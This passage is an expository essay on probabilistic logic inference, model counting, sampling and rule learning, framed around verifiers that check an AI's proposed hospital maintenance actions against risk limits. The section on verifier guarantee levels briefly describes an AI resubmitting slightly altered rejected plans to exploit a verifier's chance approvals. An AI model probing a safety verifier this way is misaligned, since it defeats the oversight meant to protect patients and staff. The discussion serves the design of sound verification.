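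Harm needs a different test. Two teams could independently define harm for the same ward, in the same language, and apply their definitions to a thousand past decisions that clinicians had already reviewed. If the teams' results often differed from each other or from the clinicians' judgments, a more expressive language would not solve the problem.

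## The cost of computing an answer

Even a perfect model of a hospital would be useless if a verifier needed a century to evaluate each action. With 1,000 basic true-or-false facts, the model would have 2^1000 possible worlds, far more than any computer could enumerate.

The number of worlds is a poor guide to how much computation an answer takes, though. If the 1,000 facts are independent pump failures and a flood requires all of them, the probability of a flood is 0.01^1000, which takes one line to work out. The amount of computation depends on how the rules connect the facts. Researchers have mapped in some detail which connections keep it manageable. Their results are encouraging for models in which many objects are alike, but much less so for models that include a wiring diagram.

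### Hard in the worst case

Suppose a model has n basic facts, each independently true with probability 1/2, and an alarm that sounds when some logical formula about them is true. All 2^n worlds are equally likely, so multiplying the probability of the alarm by 2^n gives the number of worlds in which the formula holds. A program that could always compute such probabilities quickly could therefore quickly count the solutions of any logical formula. A problem is called #P-hard if solving it quickly would allow this. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve such problems in polynomial time, since even deciding whether a formula has a solution seems to take exponential time in the worst case. Dan Roth showed in the 1990s that this kind of reasoning is #P-hard, and that for many simple classes of formula even a rough count is hard.

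Ten thousand random runs of a model will usually estimate the chance of a flood to within one percentage point, however complicated the rules are. That is too coarse for checking a limit of 0.002, and the method can fail completely when the question asks for a probability given some evidence. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating conditional probabilities is NP-hard, even if any error below 0.5 is acceptable.

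To see why, take a formula about n coin tosses and add one more coin, X. An alarm sounds if X lands heads and the formula is true, or if X lands tails and all n tosses, plus ten extra ones, land heads. If the formula has no solution, only the second case can set off the alarm, so the probability that X landed heads, given the alarm, is 0. If the formula has at least one solution, the first case is at least 1,024 times as likely as the second, so that probability is above 0.999. An estimate within 0.49 of the truth would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution. Random runs don't help, because with 50 tosses and one solution the alarm sounds about once in two million billion runs.

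These results concern the worst case, and systems such as hospitals aren't usually designed to contain the hard logic problems that produce it. A verifier can also refuse any action it can't check in time, though this blocks some harmless actions.

### Counting smokers by the group

Lifted inference saves work by treating interchangeable objects as a group. The field's standard example has a single rule, that friends of smokers smoke. With n people there are n facts about who smokes and n² about who regards whom as a friend (friendship can be one-sided, and people may count as their own friends). With ten people there are 110 such facts and 2^110, or about 10^33, possible worlds.

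To count the worlds that obey the rule, suppose first that exactly k people smoke. There are C(n,k) ways to choose them. The rule forbids a smoker from having a non-smoking friend, so the k(n − k) friendships that would run from a smoker to a non-smoker must all be false. The other n² − k(n − k) can be true or false. Adding up over k gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,2^{\,n^2-k(n-k)}$$

For two people this is 16 + 16 + 16 = 48 of the 64 worlds. For ten people the sum has only eleven terms and comes to about 2.6 × 10^30, or about one world in 500. Oddly, in 98% of the ten-person worlds that obey the rule, either everybody smokes or nobody does.

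The sum has no more terms in Markov logic, where the rule has a weight w instead of being strict. Each pair of a smoker and a non-smoker, in that order, contributes a factor of 1 + e^w, and every other pair contributes 2e^w. The same method works for a hundred identical pumps. If they fail independently and the flood depends only on how many have failed, the solver handles 101 cases instead of 2^100.

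*Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (Tóth, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method for rules with two variables. The method sorts objects into types according to their own properties, such as "smokes". For every way of dividing n objects among p types, it multiplies one factor for each object and one for each pair of objects. The number of ways to divide them grows roughly as n^(p−1), which is polynomial in n.

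However, p can double with every yes-or-no property. If a model records 20 such properties for each patient, there are about a million types, and the exponent is also about a million. Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues (2014) proved in *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting* that when the rules are part of the input and can grow, the problem is #P-complete even with two variables. Lifted inference therefore works well with many objects and few rules, but a hospital has many of both.

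### Where polynomial counting stops

"Friends of smokers smoke" mentions at most two people at a time, so it needs only two variables. For any fixed set of two-variable rules, counting takes polynomial time in the number of objects. Three variables are too many for this to hold in general. Beame and colleagues found a three-variable sentence for which counting is #P₁-complete, which makes it as hard as any counting problem whose only input is a number n. *Weighted First Order Model Counting for Two-variable Logic with Axioms* (Kuang, Kůla and colleagues, 2025) explains that if this count could be done in polynomial time, every problem a computer can solve in exponential time with lucky guesses could also be solved in exponential time without them. Few computer scientists expect that to be true.

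This matters because ordinary engineering statements often need three variables, as in "If panel A feeds panel B and B feeds panel C, then A feeds C." Counting is still easy with some three-variable rules, but no method is likely to handle them all.

Researchers have therefore been adding features to two-variable logic one at a time. Kuusisto and Lutz (2018), in *Weighted model counting beyond two-variable logic*, added statements such as "each patient has exactly one bed", and later work allowed any fixed number in place of "one".

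| Feature added to two-variable rules | Example | Polynomial in the number of objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Each nurse has exactly four patients | Yes |
| Counting remainders | Each panel feeds an even number of pumps | Yes, proved in 2026 |
| One ordering | Patients in order of arrival | Yes |
| One ordering, plus "next in line" in another | Order of arrival, and who is next in order of urgency | Yes |
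| Two full orderings | Order of arrival and order of urgency | Not in general |
| A third variable | A feeds B, B feeds C, so A feeds C | Not in general |

A model of the basement over time needs an ordering to represent one minute following another. Ordinary logic would need three variables to define an order, so Tóth and colleagues build the order into the language. They also build in the relation "comes next". A modeller could define this relation from the order, but building it in was faster in every test, sometimes exponentially.

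An algorithm that runs in polynomial time can still take a long time. In *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic*, Sun, Klipfel and colleagues (2026) counted networks in which every object is linked to exactly five others. Their bound on the running time grows as the twelfth power of the number of objects, so doubling that number could multiply the time by 4,096. The earlier bound had an exponent of roughly 36. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per run, two older programs reached at most 35 and 44 objects, while the new one handled substantially larger networks.

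Forty-four objects have 946 possible links, and so 2^946 possible worlds before the rules exclude any. Lifted counting handled this many worlds, about as many as a model with 1,000 facts would have, in under three hours. Sun and colleagues also grounded their remainder problems and gave them to two leading general-purpose counters, Ganak and ApproxMC, which became impractical at much smaller sizes. However, the benchmarks favour lifting because all the objects in them are exactly alike.

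### Wiring diagrams break the symmetry

Real pumps aren't all alike. The following maintenance example is adapted from Kůla, Kuang and colleagues (2025), *Tractable Weighted First-Order Model Counting with Bounded Treewidth Binary Evidence*. Suppose there are four pumps, and two pumps that back each other up must never be out of service together. The engineers know that the backup pairs are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, and 1 and 4. Of the 16 possible sets of pumps to service, seven are allowed: none, any single pump, 2 with 4, or 3 with 4.

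With the list of pairs, the four pumps are no longer interchangeable. Pump 1 has three partners and pump 4 has one, so knowing how many pumps are out is no longer enough. The task is now to count the sets of points in a network that contain no two joined points, a well-known #P-hard problem, even though the rule itself is as simple as the one about smokers and uses only two variables.

Facts about single objects slow inference much less than facts about pairs do. If pump 3 is old, the solver puts it in a group of old pumps and continues. Van den Broeck and Darwiche (2013), in *On the Complexity and Approximation of Binary Evidence in Lifted Inference*, describe this contrast and admit that much of the earlier literature had avoided the problem by running experiments without facts about pairs. People who rejected the whole approach because real applications lack symmetry called this problem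 the "death sentence for lifted inference".

A serious safety case consists largely of facts about pairs. For a hospital, it has to record which panel feeds which ventilator, which pipe joins which tank, which nurse looks after which patient and which drugs react with each other. An engineer who left these facts out to keep the calculation fast would be verifying a model of an average hospital instead of the actual one.

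Giving every fact its own probability also destroys the symmetry. Gribkoff, Suciu and Van den Broeck note in *Lifted Probabilistic Inference* that knowledge bases extracted from text, such as Google's Knowledge Vault, usually start out as databases in which each row is independently true with a stated probability. For such databases, Nilesh Dalvi and Dan Suciu proved that the probability of any query built from "and", "or" and "there is" either can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the database or is #P-hard to compute. The form of the query determines which.

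"Is there an infected patient who has seen a nurse?" is an easy query. For each patient, a program multiplies the chance of infection by the chance of at least one contact. The patients are independent of one another, so it can then combine them:

$$P(\text{yes}) = 1-\prod_x\Big(1-P(\text{infected}_x)\Big[1-\prod_y\big(1-P(\text{contact}_{x,y})\big)\Big]\Big)$$

The question "Is there an infected patient who has seen an unvaccinated nurse?" is hard to answer. The program can't consider patients or nurses one at a time, because two patients may have seen the same nurse and two nurses may have seen the same patient. If every patient had the same chance of infection, every nurse the same chance of being unvaccinated, and every contact the same probability, the question would be easy because it has only two variables.

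*Understanding the Complexity of Lifted Inference and Asymmetric Weighted Model Counting* (2014) proves that the dichotomy cannot be extended to classify every question expressible in first-order logic.

### Two ways to rescue some structure

Some diagrams are regular enough that they don't make counting hard. If every pump in the east wing connects to every panel on the first floor, the connections between them follow from facts about single objects, namely each pump's wing and each panel's floor. Van den Broeck and Darwiche measure a diagram by its Boolean rank, the number of such blocks needed to describe it, and prove that counting stays polynomial as long as the rank has a fixed limit. However, most real tables of connections have nearly the highest possible rank.

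Kůla and colleagues instead use treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, a ring has treewidth 2 and a dense mesh has a high treewidth. Their method processes the network a few objects at a time, and for the objects already processed it stores only the number of each type. It takes polynomial time for any fixed treewidth, but in the smokers example each extra unit of treewidth multiplies the bound on the running time by at least eight.

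Each measure can be low when the other is high. If each of 100 pumps has its own panel, the diagram has Boolean rank 100, the worst possible, but treewidth 1. If every pump connects to all 100 panels, the rank is 1 and the treewidth is 100. The treewidth method should work well for a hospital where dedicated lines branch out from a few main supplies, but neither method is probably suited to one where staff move freely between wards.

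Kůla and colleagues tested their method on a laptop, with a population made up of groups of three mutual friends who could also have other friends. It was significantly faster than three other counters and scaled to large populations. They also fixed the population at 60 and varied the group size, which changed the treewidth. Someone planning to use the method on a real site would need to know the treewidth.

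Van den Broeck and Darwiche also propose changing the evidence slightly to make it more regular. In one of their examples, dropping a single block lowers the rank from three to two but makes one true fact false. This may be acceptable for predicting links between web pages. In a safety case, the altered fact could be that a cable connects the building to its backup generator, and the verifier's answer would then be exact only for a building without that cable. Using the method there would require a proof that the change can only raise the calculated risk.

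### Compiling a model once and using it many times

A verifier has to answer many questions about the same building, so it helps to do the hard computation in advance. Knowledge compilation does this by turning a logical formula into a circuit that makes counting easy. *First-Order Knowledge Compilation for Probabilistic Reasoning* (Van den Broeck, 2015) gives the steps: write the formula, compile it, fix the observed values, then count.

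Parts of the circuit joined by "and" must share no basic facts, so their probabilities multiply. Alternatives joined by "or" must not both be true, so their probabilities add. For the basement, the circuit is "the power fails, or the power holds and pump A is out and pump B is out". Its value is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0010999. If the AI proposes servicing pump A, the verifier keeps the same logic, replaces pump A's 0.01 with 1, and gets 0.01099.

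Once a model has been compiled into a circuit, each evaluation takes one pass through it. Compilation may take a very long time, and for some formulas every circuit of this kind is exponentially large. Still, a hospital could compile its model over a weekend and then check hundreds of proposed actions a minute, provided that the circuit fits in memory and the model's structure doesn't change.

Grounding also hides symmetry that people use without effort. In *Towards High-Level Probabilistic Reasoning with Lifted Inference*, Van den Broeck asks for the probability that the last card in a shuffled deck is a spade, given that the first is the queen of hearts. The answer is 13/51, because the other 51 cards are equally likely to be last and 13 of them are spades. A grounded version has 52 × 52 = 2,704 separate facts about which card is where, which obscure this symmetry. Van den Broeck concludes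 that lifted inference is strictly more powerful than grounded inference for this kind of reasoning.

Compilers can work on the general rules directly. *Towards Practical First-Order Model Counting* (Kidambi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Gantry, which turns rules into a C++ program that takes the numbers of objects as its inputs. From the rules "every pump has exactly one panel" and "every panel has exactly one pump", it would produce a program that counts the possible pairings of any number of pumps and panels. In the paper's experiments, Gantry handled more than 500,000 times as many objects as the previous best. Because the program's inputs are only numbers, this result applies to questions that depend only on how many objects there are, and doesn't indicate performance on a hospital with a particular wiring diagram.

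Compilation also helps when engineers know failure rates only as ranges, because the same circuit can be reused for every combination of minimum and maximum rates. If one pass takes a millisecond, 20 unknown rates need 2^20 passes, or about 17 minutes, and 40 would take 35 years. When a higher failure rate can only raise the risk, as with the pumps, one pass is enough, because the worst case has every rate at its maximum. This shortcut fails for a valve that has to open in a fire and stay shut in a flood, because sticking shut is dangerous in a fire but protective in a flood.

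Unconstrained human choices make an answer harder to compute in a different way. In the basement example, the solver can immediately identify the technician's worst choice, which is to leave pump A off. In a larger model, it may have to search for the worst choices within each possible world as well as add up the worlds' probabilities. *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* proves that inference in such models can be harder in the worst case than ordinary counting. A verifier for a hospital would have to do this kind of search wherever the model lists what staff might do.

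### An answer that comes with its own proof

Counting programs are complicated, and a bug could cause a dangerous action to be approved. In certified counting, the counter also produces a certificate that a much simpler program can check. Bryant, Nawrocki, Avigad and Heule developed such a system in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Verified Model Counting* (2023). Its certificate contains the compiled circuit and a proof that the circuit means the same as the original formula. The checker confirms that the proof is valid and that the circuit's "and" and "or" parts obey their restrictions, then does the arithmetic itself. The researchers proved the checker correct in the proof language Lean.

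This already exists and is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues want from a verifier, but it has two gaps. The certificate starts from the logical formula, so checking it would not reveal a mistake in translating the nine-line program into that formula. A certificate can also be as large as the circuit, which limits the method to problems that a counter can already solve.

The lifted counters above don't produce such a certificate. Sun and colleagues tested theirs and found that some of its counts matched known integer sequences, which is good evidence that it works but doesn't prove any particular answer. Certifying lifted counts should be feasible, because the reasoning behind them is often short. A proof assistant could check the derivation of the smokers' sum once, and the result would hold for any number of people.

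A verifier often doesn't need an exact count. To approve the normal arrangement of the basement, it only has to show that the flood risk is at most 0.002. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the risk is at most 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011. Anyone can check this bound without counting worlds.

Fault-tree analysts use the same shortcut in much larger systems by listing the combinations of failures that cause an accident. The list has to be complete and can be exponentially long. The sum of their probabilities can also be far too high when the combinations overlap. But for a system with a few dominant ways to fail, a crude bound may be sound and tight enough, so it would be a mistake to judge the whole approach by how much computation exact answers need.

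### Three million runs without a flood

When counting is too slow, a verifier can run simulations instead, using the same arithmetic as for the self-driving car. To show with 95% confidence that at most one run in a million fails, the verifier needs about three million runs without a failure, because (1 − 0.000001)^N, the chance of N runs without a failure at that rate, falls to 5% at N = 2,995,732. For a failure rate limit of ε, the verifier needs about 3/ε runs. If one run fails, the one-in-a-million limit requires about 4.7 million runs in total.

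Simulating a mile takes much less time than driving one, though. At 1,000 runs a second, three million runs take 50 minutes. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites targets of one failure per 10,000 items for a robot that handles objects and one per billion flight hours for aircraft. The robot needs about 30,000 runs, which take half a minute. The aircraft needs three billion simulated hours, which would take 35 days at 1,000 simulated hours a second. That may be acceptable for certifying a new design once, but it rules out plain sampling for a verifier that has to approve a different action every minute.

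Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures more common in the simulation and then correcting for it. Suppose each pump fails in half of the simulated weeks instead of 1%. Both now fail in a quarter of the runs, and each of those runs counts for (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004 of a run. The estimate is 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001, the correct chance that both fail, and a few hundred runs are enough to get close to it. Splitting divides a rare event into stages. Suppose water has to pass three marks on its way to the ceiling, and each step has probability 0.01. Only about one run in a million would pass all three, but the simulator can copy the runs that reach one mark and continue from there, so it needs far fewer runs.

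Both techniques depend on knowing how the system is likely to fail. If an engineer raises the pumps' failure rate but forgets to raise the power supply's, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs will include no power failure. In that case the estimate would be about 0.0001, a tenth of the right value, and it would look precise because the runs agreed so closely. Plain sampling is slower, but its confidence level doesn't depend on predicting how the system will fail.

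He and colleagues suggest proving that a large set of scenarios is safe, then sampling only the rest. If the proven set covers 99% of what happens, the remaining 1% needs a failure rate below one in 10,000 to keep the overall rate below one in a million. Establishing that takes 30,000 runs instead of three million. This seems the most practical use of a partial model. But it requires a reliable estimate of how often the system leaves the proven set, and an AI that chooses its own actions might leave it more often than past data suggest.

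### What each method can guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and say a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above. They don't assign this field's methods to levels in detail, but most fit one fairly naturally.

| Level | What the verifier provides | Matching method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | None |
| 1–2 | Ad hoc tests, then a standard set of tests | A few chosen scenarios |
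| 3 | Tests with randomised details | Random simulation without a confidence calculation |
| 4–5 | An automated search for failures, from outside the system and then using its internal states | A search for one world with a flood |
| 6 | An estimate that would converge with unlimited time | Many sampling methods that condition on evidence |
| 7 | The same, with a search of likely weak points first | Importance sampling aimed at suspected failures |
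| 8 | A known limit on the error after a finite time | Plain sampling with a confidence level, approximate counting |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure | Exact counting, ideally with a certificate |
| 10 | A sound bound with a proof that people can read | The basement calculation, the smokers' sum |

ApproxMC is at level 8 because it can be wrong. With the settings Sun and colleagues used, its estimate should be within about 5% of the true count at least 90% of the time. Bengio's Predictor would be at level 6 at best, since a trained network's estimates converge only in the limit.

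The step from level 8 to level 9 matters more than it looks. A verifier with 95% confidence that checks 1,000 dangerous actions could approve about 50 of them by chance, and an AI allowed to resubmit rejected plans with small changes will benefit from every such error. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes less than five times as many runs. The step from level 9 to level 10 matters less, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that level 9 is enough for a formal proof that a short program can check.

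### A trial on real wiring diagrams

Hospitals already have wiring diagrams, pipe plans and staff rotas. Researchers could encode these from several hospitals, take failure rates from maintenance logs, and give the available solvers a few thousand proposed maintenance jobs to check. They would record the treewidth of each diagram and the share of jobs for which a solver produced a certified bound within a minute. The bound would also have to be tight enough to allow approval of jobs that the hospitals' engineers consider safe.

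If that share were above 95%, the amount of computation required would no longer be a good reason to doubt explicit models of infrastructure. If the treewidths ran into the hundreds and most jobs timed out, verifiers would have to rely on sampling and could not check limits as strict as one in a billion for everyday decisions. The rotas are the most likely source of high treewidths. Pipes and cables mostly branch, but a nurse who covers three wards in one night links dozens of otherwise unconnected patients.

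## Learning rules and probabilities from data

Someone has to supply a model before a solver can compute anything. A person wrote the basement program's rules and took its failure rates from a maintenance log. A model of a hospital would need thousands of rules and numbers, and researchers in statistical relational learning have tried for three decades to extract such rules and numbers from records. They have become fairly good at fitting numbers to existing rules, but learning the rules has proved much harder.

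### Fitting numbers to given rules

Probabilities in ProbLog can be very easy to learn. Jaeger and Schulte (2018) point out in *Inference, Learning, and Population Size* that when the records cover every basic fact, the best-fitting probability is the observed frequency. For example, a pump that failed in 5 of 500 weeks gets a weekly failure probability of 0.01.

Most records are incomplete, though. If the log lists floods but not their causes, a program can use expectation–maximisation. It starts with a guess at the probabilities and uses it to calculate how probable each cause is, given that a flood happened. With the basement's numbers, each flood counts as 0.91 of a power failure and 0.10 of a failure of pump A. The program uses the totals of these fractions to update its probabilities, then repeats until they stop changing. Every round needs a new set of probability calculations.

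Markov logic has no such shortcut even with complete records, because the effect of each weight depends on the other rules. Richardson and Domingos start with arbitrary weights and adjust them step by step to make the recorded data x more probable. The slope for the weight of rule i is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\log P_w(x) = n_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_w[n_i]$$

Here n_i(x) is the number of ground copies of the rule that hold in the data, and the last term is the average number that would hold under the current weights. If the rule holds more often in the data than the weights imply, its weight goes up.

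Suppose 99 of 100 pumps work, and the only rule is "this pump works". At weight 0, the expected number of working pumps is 50, so the slope is 99 − 50 = 49 and the weight rises. The weight stops rising at 4.6, where the expected number is 99.

The expected count is easy to find here because the rule concerns one pump at a time. When rules link objects to each other, computing the count requires a sum over all possible worlds, and the result changes whenever a weight does. The program must therefore repeat the slow inference described in the previous section at every training step. Richardson and Domingos tried estimating the counts by random sampling on a database about one university department. After 24 hours the samples were still far from reliable, and they estimated that full training would take 20 to 400 days.

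Switching to pseudo-likelihood, which scores each fact separately given the recorded values of the facts that share a rule with it, avoided the sum over worlds and cut training to 16 minutes. But this method trains the weights for cases where all those other facts are known. A verifier has to follow a chain of unknown consequences from a proposed action to a possible flood, and weights fitted by pseudo-likelihood can give poor results on long chains.

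### Searching for the rules

Suppose a database has 20 relations between pairs of objects, and a rule may mention up to five objects. That allows 20 × 5 × 5 = 500 conditions, or 1,000 with their negations. Choosing five of these conditions for each rule gives about 8 trillion candidate rules. At least 68 billion remain even if we count rules that differ only in their variable names as one.

Kok and Domingos (2005) report in *Learning the Structure of Markov Logic Networks* that fitting the weights for one set of rules took about three minutes. At that speed, trying every candidate rule would take nearly 400,000 years. A model needs many rules at once, so the number of possible models is far larger than the number of candidate rules.

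Their program searches greedily instead. It starts with rules that have a single condition, adds or removes one condition at a time, refits the weights and keeps the best few candidates. It scores candidates by fit to the data minus a penalty for length. Once no change helps, the program adds the best rule to the model and starts again. Refitting is quick because it begins from the current weights, which seldom change much, and because the program estimates its counts from random samples.

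A greedy search can miss conditions that matter only in combination. For example, a valve may have to open in a fire and shut in a flood. If fires and floods are equally common, and the valve sticks open as often as shut, then neither the type of emergency nor the valve's position predicts harm on its own. The search can therefore discard both conditions before testing them together.

Other programs start from the data. They look for chains of true facts that share objects, such as "panel 3 feeds pump A", "panel 3 failed" and "pump A stopped", and turn each chain into a general rule. Kok and Domingos (2010) note in *Learning Markov Logic Networks Using Structural Motifs* that existing programs could learn only rules with four or five conditions. Their program, LSM, uses random walks to find groups of closely linked objects and searches each recurring pattern only once. It was 100 to 100,000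 times faster than the best earlier programs and at least as accurate.

This is a sensible way to learn what usually happens, but a poor fit for safety. A chain of facts must have occurred at least once before a program can generalise from it, and LSM discards patterns that occur too rarely. The program would therefore find no pattern for a combination of failures that has never happened.

Rule learners for ProbLog, such as ProbFOIL, adapt an older logic-programming method called FOIL. They start with the event of interest, such as a flood, and add conditions one by one until the rule fits the examples well. They learn rules for one event at a time, which narrows the search, but the search is still greedy.

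### The record on the classic benchmarks

For years researchers tested these programs on the same few small databases. UW-CSE describes the computer science department at the University of Washington, including who teaches which course and who advises whom. In the version that Kok and Domingos used, 3,212 of about 4.1 million possible facts were true. Cora contains 1,295 citations of 112 research papers, and a program has to work out which citations refer to the same paper. WebKB has 4,165 web pages from four universities, which a program has to sort into types such as course pages and staff pages.

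On UW-CSE, a program that answered "false" to every question would be right 99.9% of the time. Kok and Domingos therefore used the area under the precision–recall curve, which does not count true negatives. The area is 1 for a program that ranks every true fact above every false one.

| Method | UW-CSE | Cora |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules without weights | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Hand-written rules with learned weights | 0.43 | 0.81 |
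| Rules and weights both learned from data | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method | 0.39 | 0.10 |

The hand-written rule sets were small, with 94 rules for UW-CSE and 26 for Cora. Adding weights to them helped a great deal on both databases. Learning rules as well as weights improved the UW-CSE score further but made almost no difference on Cora. The rule search for UW-CSE took an average of 5.3 hours on a cluster of 15 machines.

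These results look better than they are, because the programs predicted each fact with all the others known. A harder test in 2009 hid all the facts of one type at once, removed some trivially easy questions and gave the programs no hints about the form of the rules. On this test, a faster version of the same search scored 0.18 on UW-CSE and 0.17 on Cora, down from 0.47 and 0.78 on the original test. Richardson and Domingos had also set a hard task, predicting who advises whom in an area of the department that the program had not seen. Their best score was 0.22, using hand-written rules.

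Today's computers would finish these searches much sooner. But a verifier needs accurate probabilities of rare harm, and these tests mostly measured whether programs ranked likely relationships above unlikely ones.

### Training networks and rules together

More recent systems let a neural network supply some of the facts. In DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, a network takes an image as input and outputs probabilities that a ProbLog program then uses. In the standard demonstration, the network is trained on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The program contains the rule for addition, so training the system to get the sums right teaches the network to recognise the individual digits.

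Belle describes two related approaches. One penalizes a network during training when its predictions conflict with logical constraints, with the penalty calculated by weighted model counting. The other learns the compiled circuit directly from data, so the finished model is quick to evaluate. This removes much of the computational burden, but a large learned circuit may be no easier to read than a network.

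A correct final answer doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the right facts. Suppose a camera films the pump room, a network estimates which pumps are out, and people label the footage only with whether the basement flooded. The flood rule treats the two pumps alike, so a network that swaps pump A and pump B fits the labels perfectly. If pump B then breaks, the network reports that pump A is out, and the AI proposes servicing pump A. The program classifies this as safe, because its inputs show pump B running and pump A already out. But the service shuts down the only working pump. A few images with the broken pump labelled would prevent this particular mistake, but someone has to realise they are needed.

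### When the population changes size

A model can fit its training data well and still fail at a site of a different size. Suppose faults in neighbouring rooms can set off a room's alarm, and a program learns that the probability of an alarm is sigmoid(−3 + 0.5k), where k is the number of neighbours with a fault. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. If each room has 10 neighbours and the fault rate is 10%, k is about 1 and the probability is 0.08. In a building with the same fault rate but 100 neighbours per room, k is about 10 and the same parameters give a probability of 0.88.

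This model raises too many alarms, but with a negative weight it would raise too few. Weitkämper gives an example of an error in this second direction, in which a weight fitted to 100 objects is applied to 1,000.

Weitkämper's remedy is to use proportions instead of counts. With sigmoid(−3 + 5k/n), where n is the number of neighbours, the probability is 0.08 in both buildings. But if each faulty neighbour sends a surge down a shared cable, the number of faults matters rather than the proportion, and 0.88 may be correct. Records from buildings with 10 neighbours fit both formulas equally well, so choosing between them requires an engineer who understands the cause, or data from buildings of several sizes.

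In Markov logic, a rule with a tiny weight can have a large effect when there are many objects. Suppose a rule about pairs of objects has a weight of 0.001. With 10 objects there are 100 ordered pairs, and a world where every pair obeys the rule is only 1.1 times as probable as one where none does, other things being equal. With 100 objects there are 10,000 ordered pairs, and it is about 22,000 times as probable.

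*Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* (Koponen, 2025) proves a general version of this. Under mild conditions, any positive weight on a single rule, however small, eventually gives a completely different distribution from a weight of zero as the population grows. The paper also studies a rule like "no panel connects to two others". The probability that this rule holds everywhere approaches 1 as its weight increases with the number of panels fixed, but approaches 0 as the number of panels increases with the weight fixed. A weight that makes the rule nearly certain to hold throughout a clinic could therefore leave it almost certain to fail somewhere in a large enough hospital.

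Koponen finds that when a model has a single yes-or-no property, such as having the flu, the weights do determine how a large population behaves, and that behavior takes little computation to predict.

### What projectivity costs

Projectivity would prevent these surprises. A model is projective if its probabilities for any group of objects stay the same however many other objects exist. Formally, let Q⁽ⁿ⁾ be the distribution over worlds with n objects. Ignoring all but m of the objects in Q⁽ⁿ⁾ must give Q⁽ᵐ⁾, and renaming the objects must not change any probabilities.

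Projectivity lets a solver answer a question about pump A and panel 3 while ignoring every other object in the hospital. It also lets a program learn from part of a network without knowing how large the whole is, provided that the part is a random sample. Researchers often collect network data by following links instead, for example by tracing each patient's contacts, and Jaeger and Schulte warn that the usual calculation isn't valid for such data.

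Random sampling isn't quite enough either. In one of the paper's examples, a projective model uses the same parameter for the probability that an object is red and the probability that two objects are linked. Half the objects are red and none are linked. Estimating the shared parameter from samples of two objects gives 1/6, while estimating it from the full population of 100 gives about 0.005. Using a separate parameter for each probability solves the problem.

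The main drawback of projectivity is that the model can represent very little about how objects affect one another. Jaeger and Schulte give restrictions that guarantee projectivity. In Markov logic, all the conditions in a rule must mention exactly the same variables, which excludes "friends of smokers smoke". In ProbLog, the "if" part of a rule can't mention an object that the conclusion doesn't. Under these restrictions, a pump's age can affect its failure rate, and the properties of two pumps can affect whether they are connected, but a patient's risk can't depend on whether some other patient is infected.

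The basement program also breaks this condition, because the station runs if *some* pump is not out. Adding a third pump lowers the flood risk, as it should, and a projective model could not represent that benefit.

Choosing different rules wouldn't help, since Weitkämper (2021) proves in *An asymptotic analysis of probabilistic logic programming* that every projective ProbLog program is equivalent to one that meets these restrictions. Jaeger and Schulte (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Projectivity for Statistical Relational Models*, describe a class of models with hidden variables that contains exactly the projective models, but ProbLog can express only some of these models.

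Requiring projectivity throughout a safety model would therefore be a mistake. Weitkämper's result is also somewhat reassuring about ordinary ProbLog programs, because their probabilities converge as the population grows, but the limit may not be useful. If each contact has a 0.1% chance of infecting a patient, the risk is 1% with 10 contacts, 63% with 1,000 and almost 100% with 10,000. A modeller has to decide whether a patient in a bigger hospital has more contacts.

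Switching from Markov logic to a better-behaved language can also reduce what the model can express. Koponen shows that Markov logic can describe mutual influence, such as people giving each other the flu, in ways that one broad class of Bayesian-network languages cannot. Languages in that class can also describe things that Markov logic cannot, so neither kind of language can fully replace the other.

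### Missing records and rare failures

The Markov logic programs described above treat any fact missing from the database as false. This assumption is convenient for a university website but dangerous for a maintenance log. If technicians record only half of all pump failures, the estimated failure rate drops from 0.01 to 0.005, and the estimated chance that both pumps fail drops to a quarter of its true value.

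Expectation–maximisation treats missing facts as unknown, which is better, but it can't recover information missing from the records. Suppose a log shows only that the basement floods in 0.11% of weeks. This could result from perfect pumps and a power supply that fails in 0.11% of weeks, or from a perfect power supply and pumps that each fail in 3.3% of weeks. Both models fit the log equally well, but when pump A is out for a service, the flood risk is 0.11% under the first and 3.3% under the second. The verifier would approve the service under the first model and reject it under the second.

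Records can also mislead about what an action does. Suppose old pumps fail in 4% of weeks, or 2% after a service, and new pumps fail in 0.5%. If technicians service all the old pumps and none of the new ones, serviced pumps will fail four times as often as the others in the log. A program without data on the pumps' ages could learn that servicing a pump makes it less reliable, when servicing halves an old pump's failure rate.

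Rare failures make probabilities hard to estimate even when the records are perfect. Two pumps produce 104 pump-weeks of data a year. If each pump has a weekly failure rate of 0.01, a year's log has a 35% chance of containing no failures, and the best-fitting probability would then be zero. A range is safer than a single estimate, because a year without a failure gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.028. If the pumps fail independently and the power supply's failure rate is known, that bound is enough to put the flood risk below 0.002.

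Independence is much harder to check. If it holds, both pumps fail in the same week about once in 192 years, so no single building's log is long enough to test it. A thousand similar buildings would have about five such weeks a year. Pooling their records is probably the best way to learn about rare combinations, but it assumes that the buildings are similar, which can be false if they differ in size.

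### Asking experts

Experts can fill some of these gaps, though asking them for probabilities is slow. If an event has ten possible causes, a full Bayesian-network table needs 2^10 = 1,024 numbers. At ten minutes each, that would take an expert about 170 hours. If each cause acts independently, a ProbLog program with one rule per cause needs only ten numbers, which would take 100 minutes. The expert should have a chance to reject this independence assumption.

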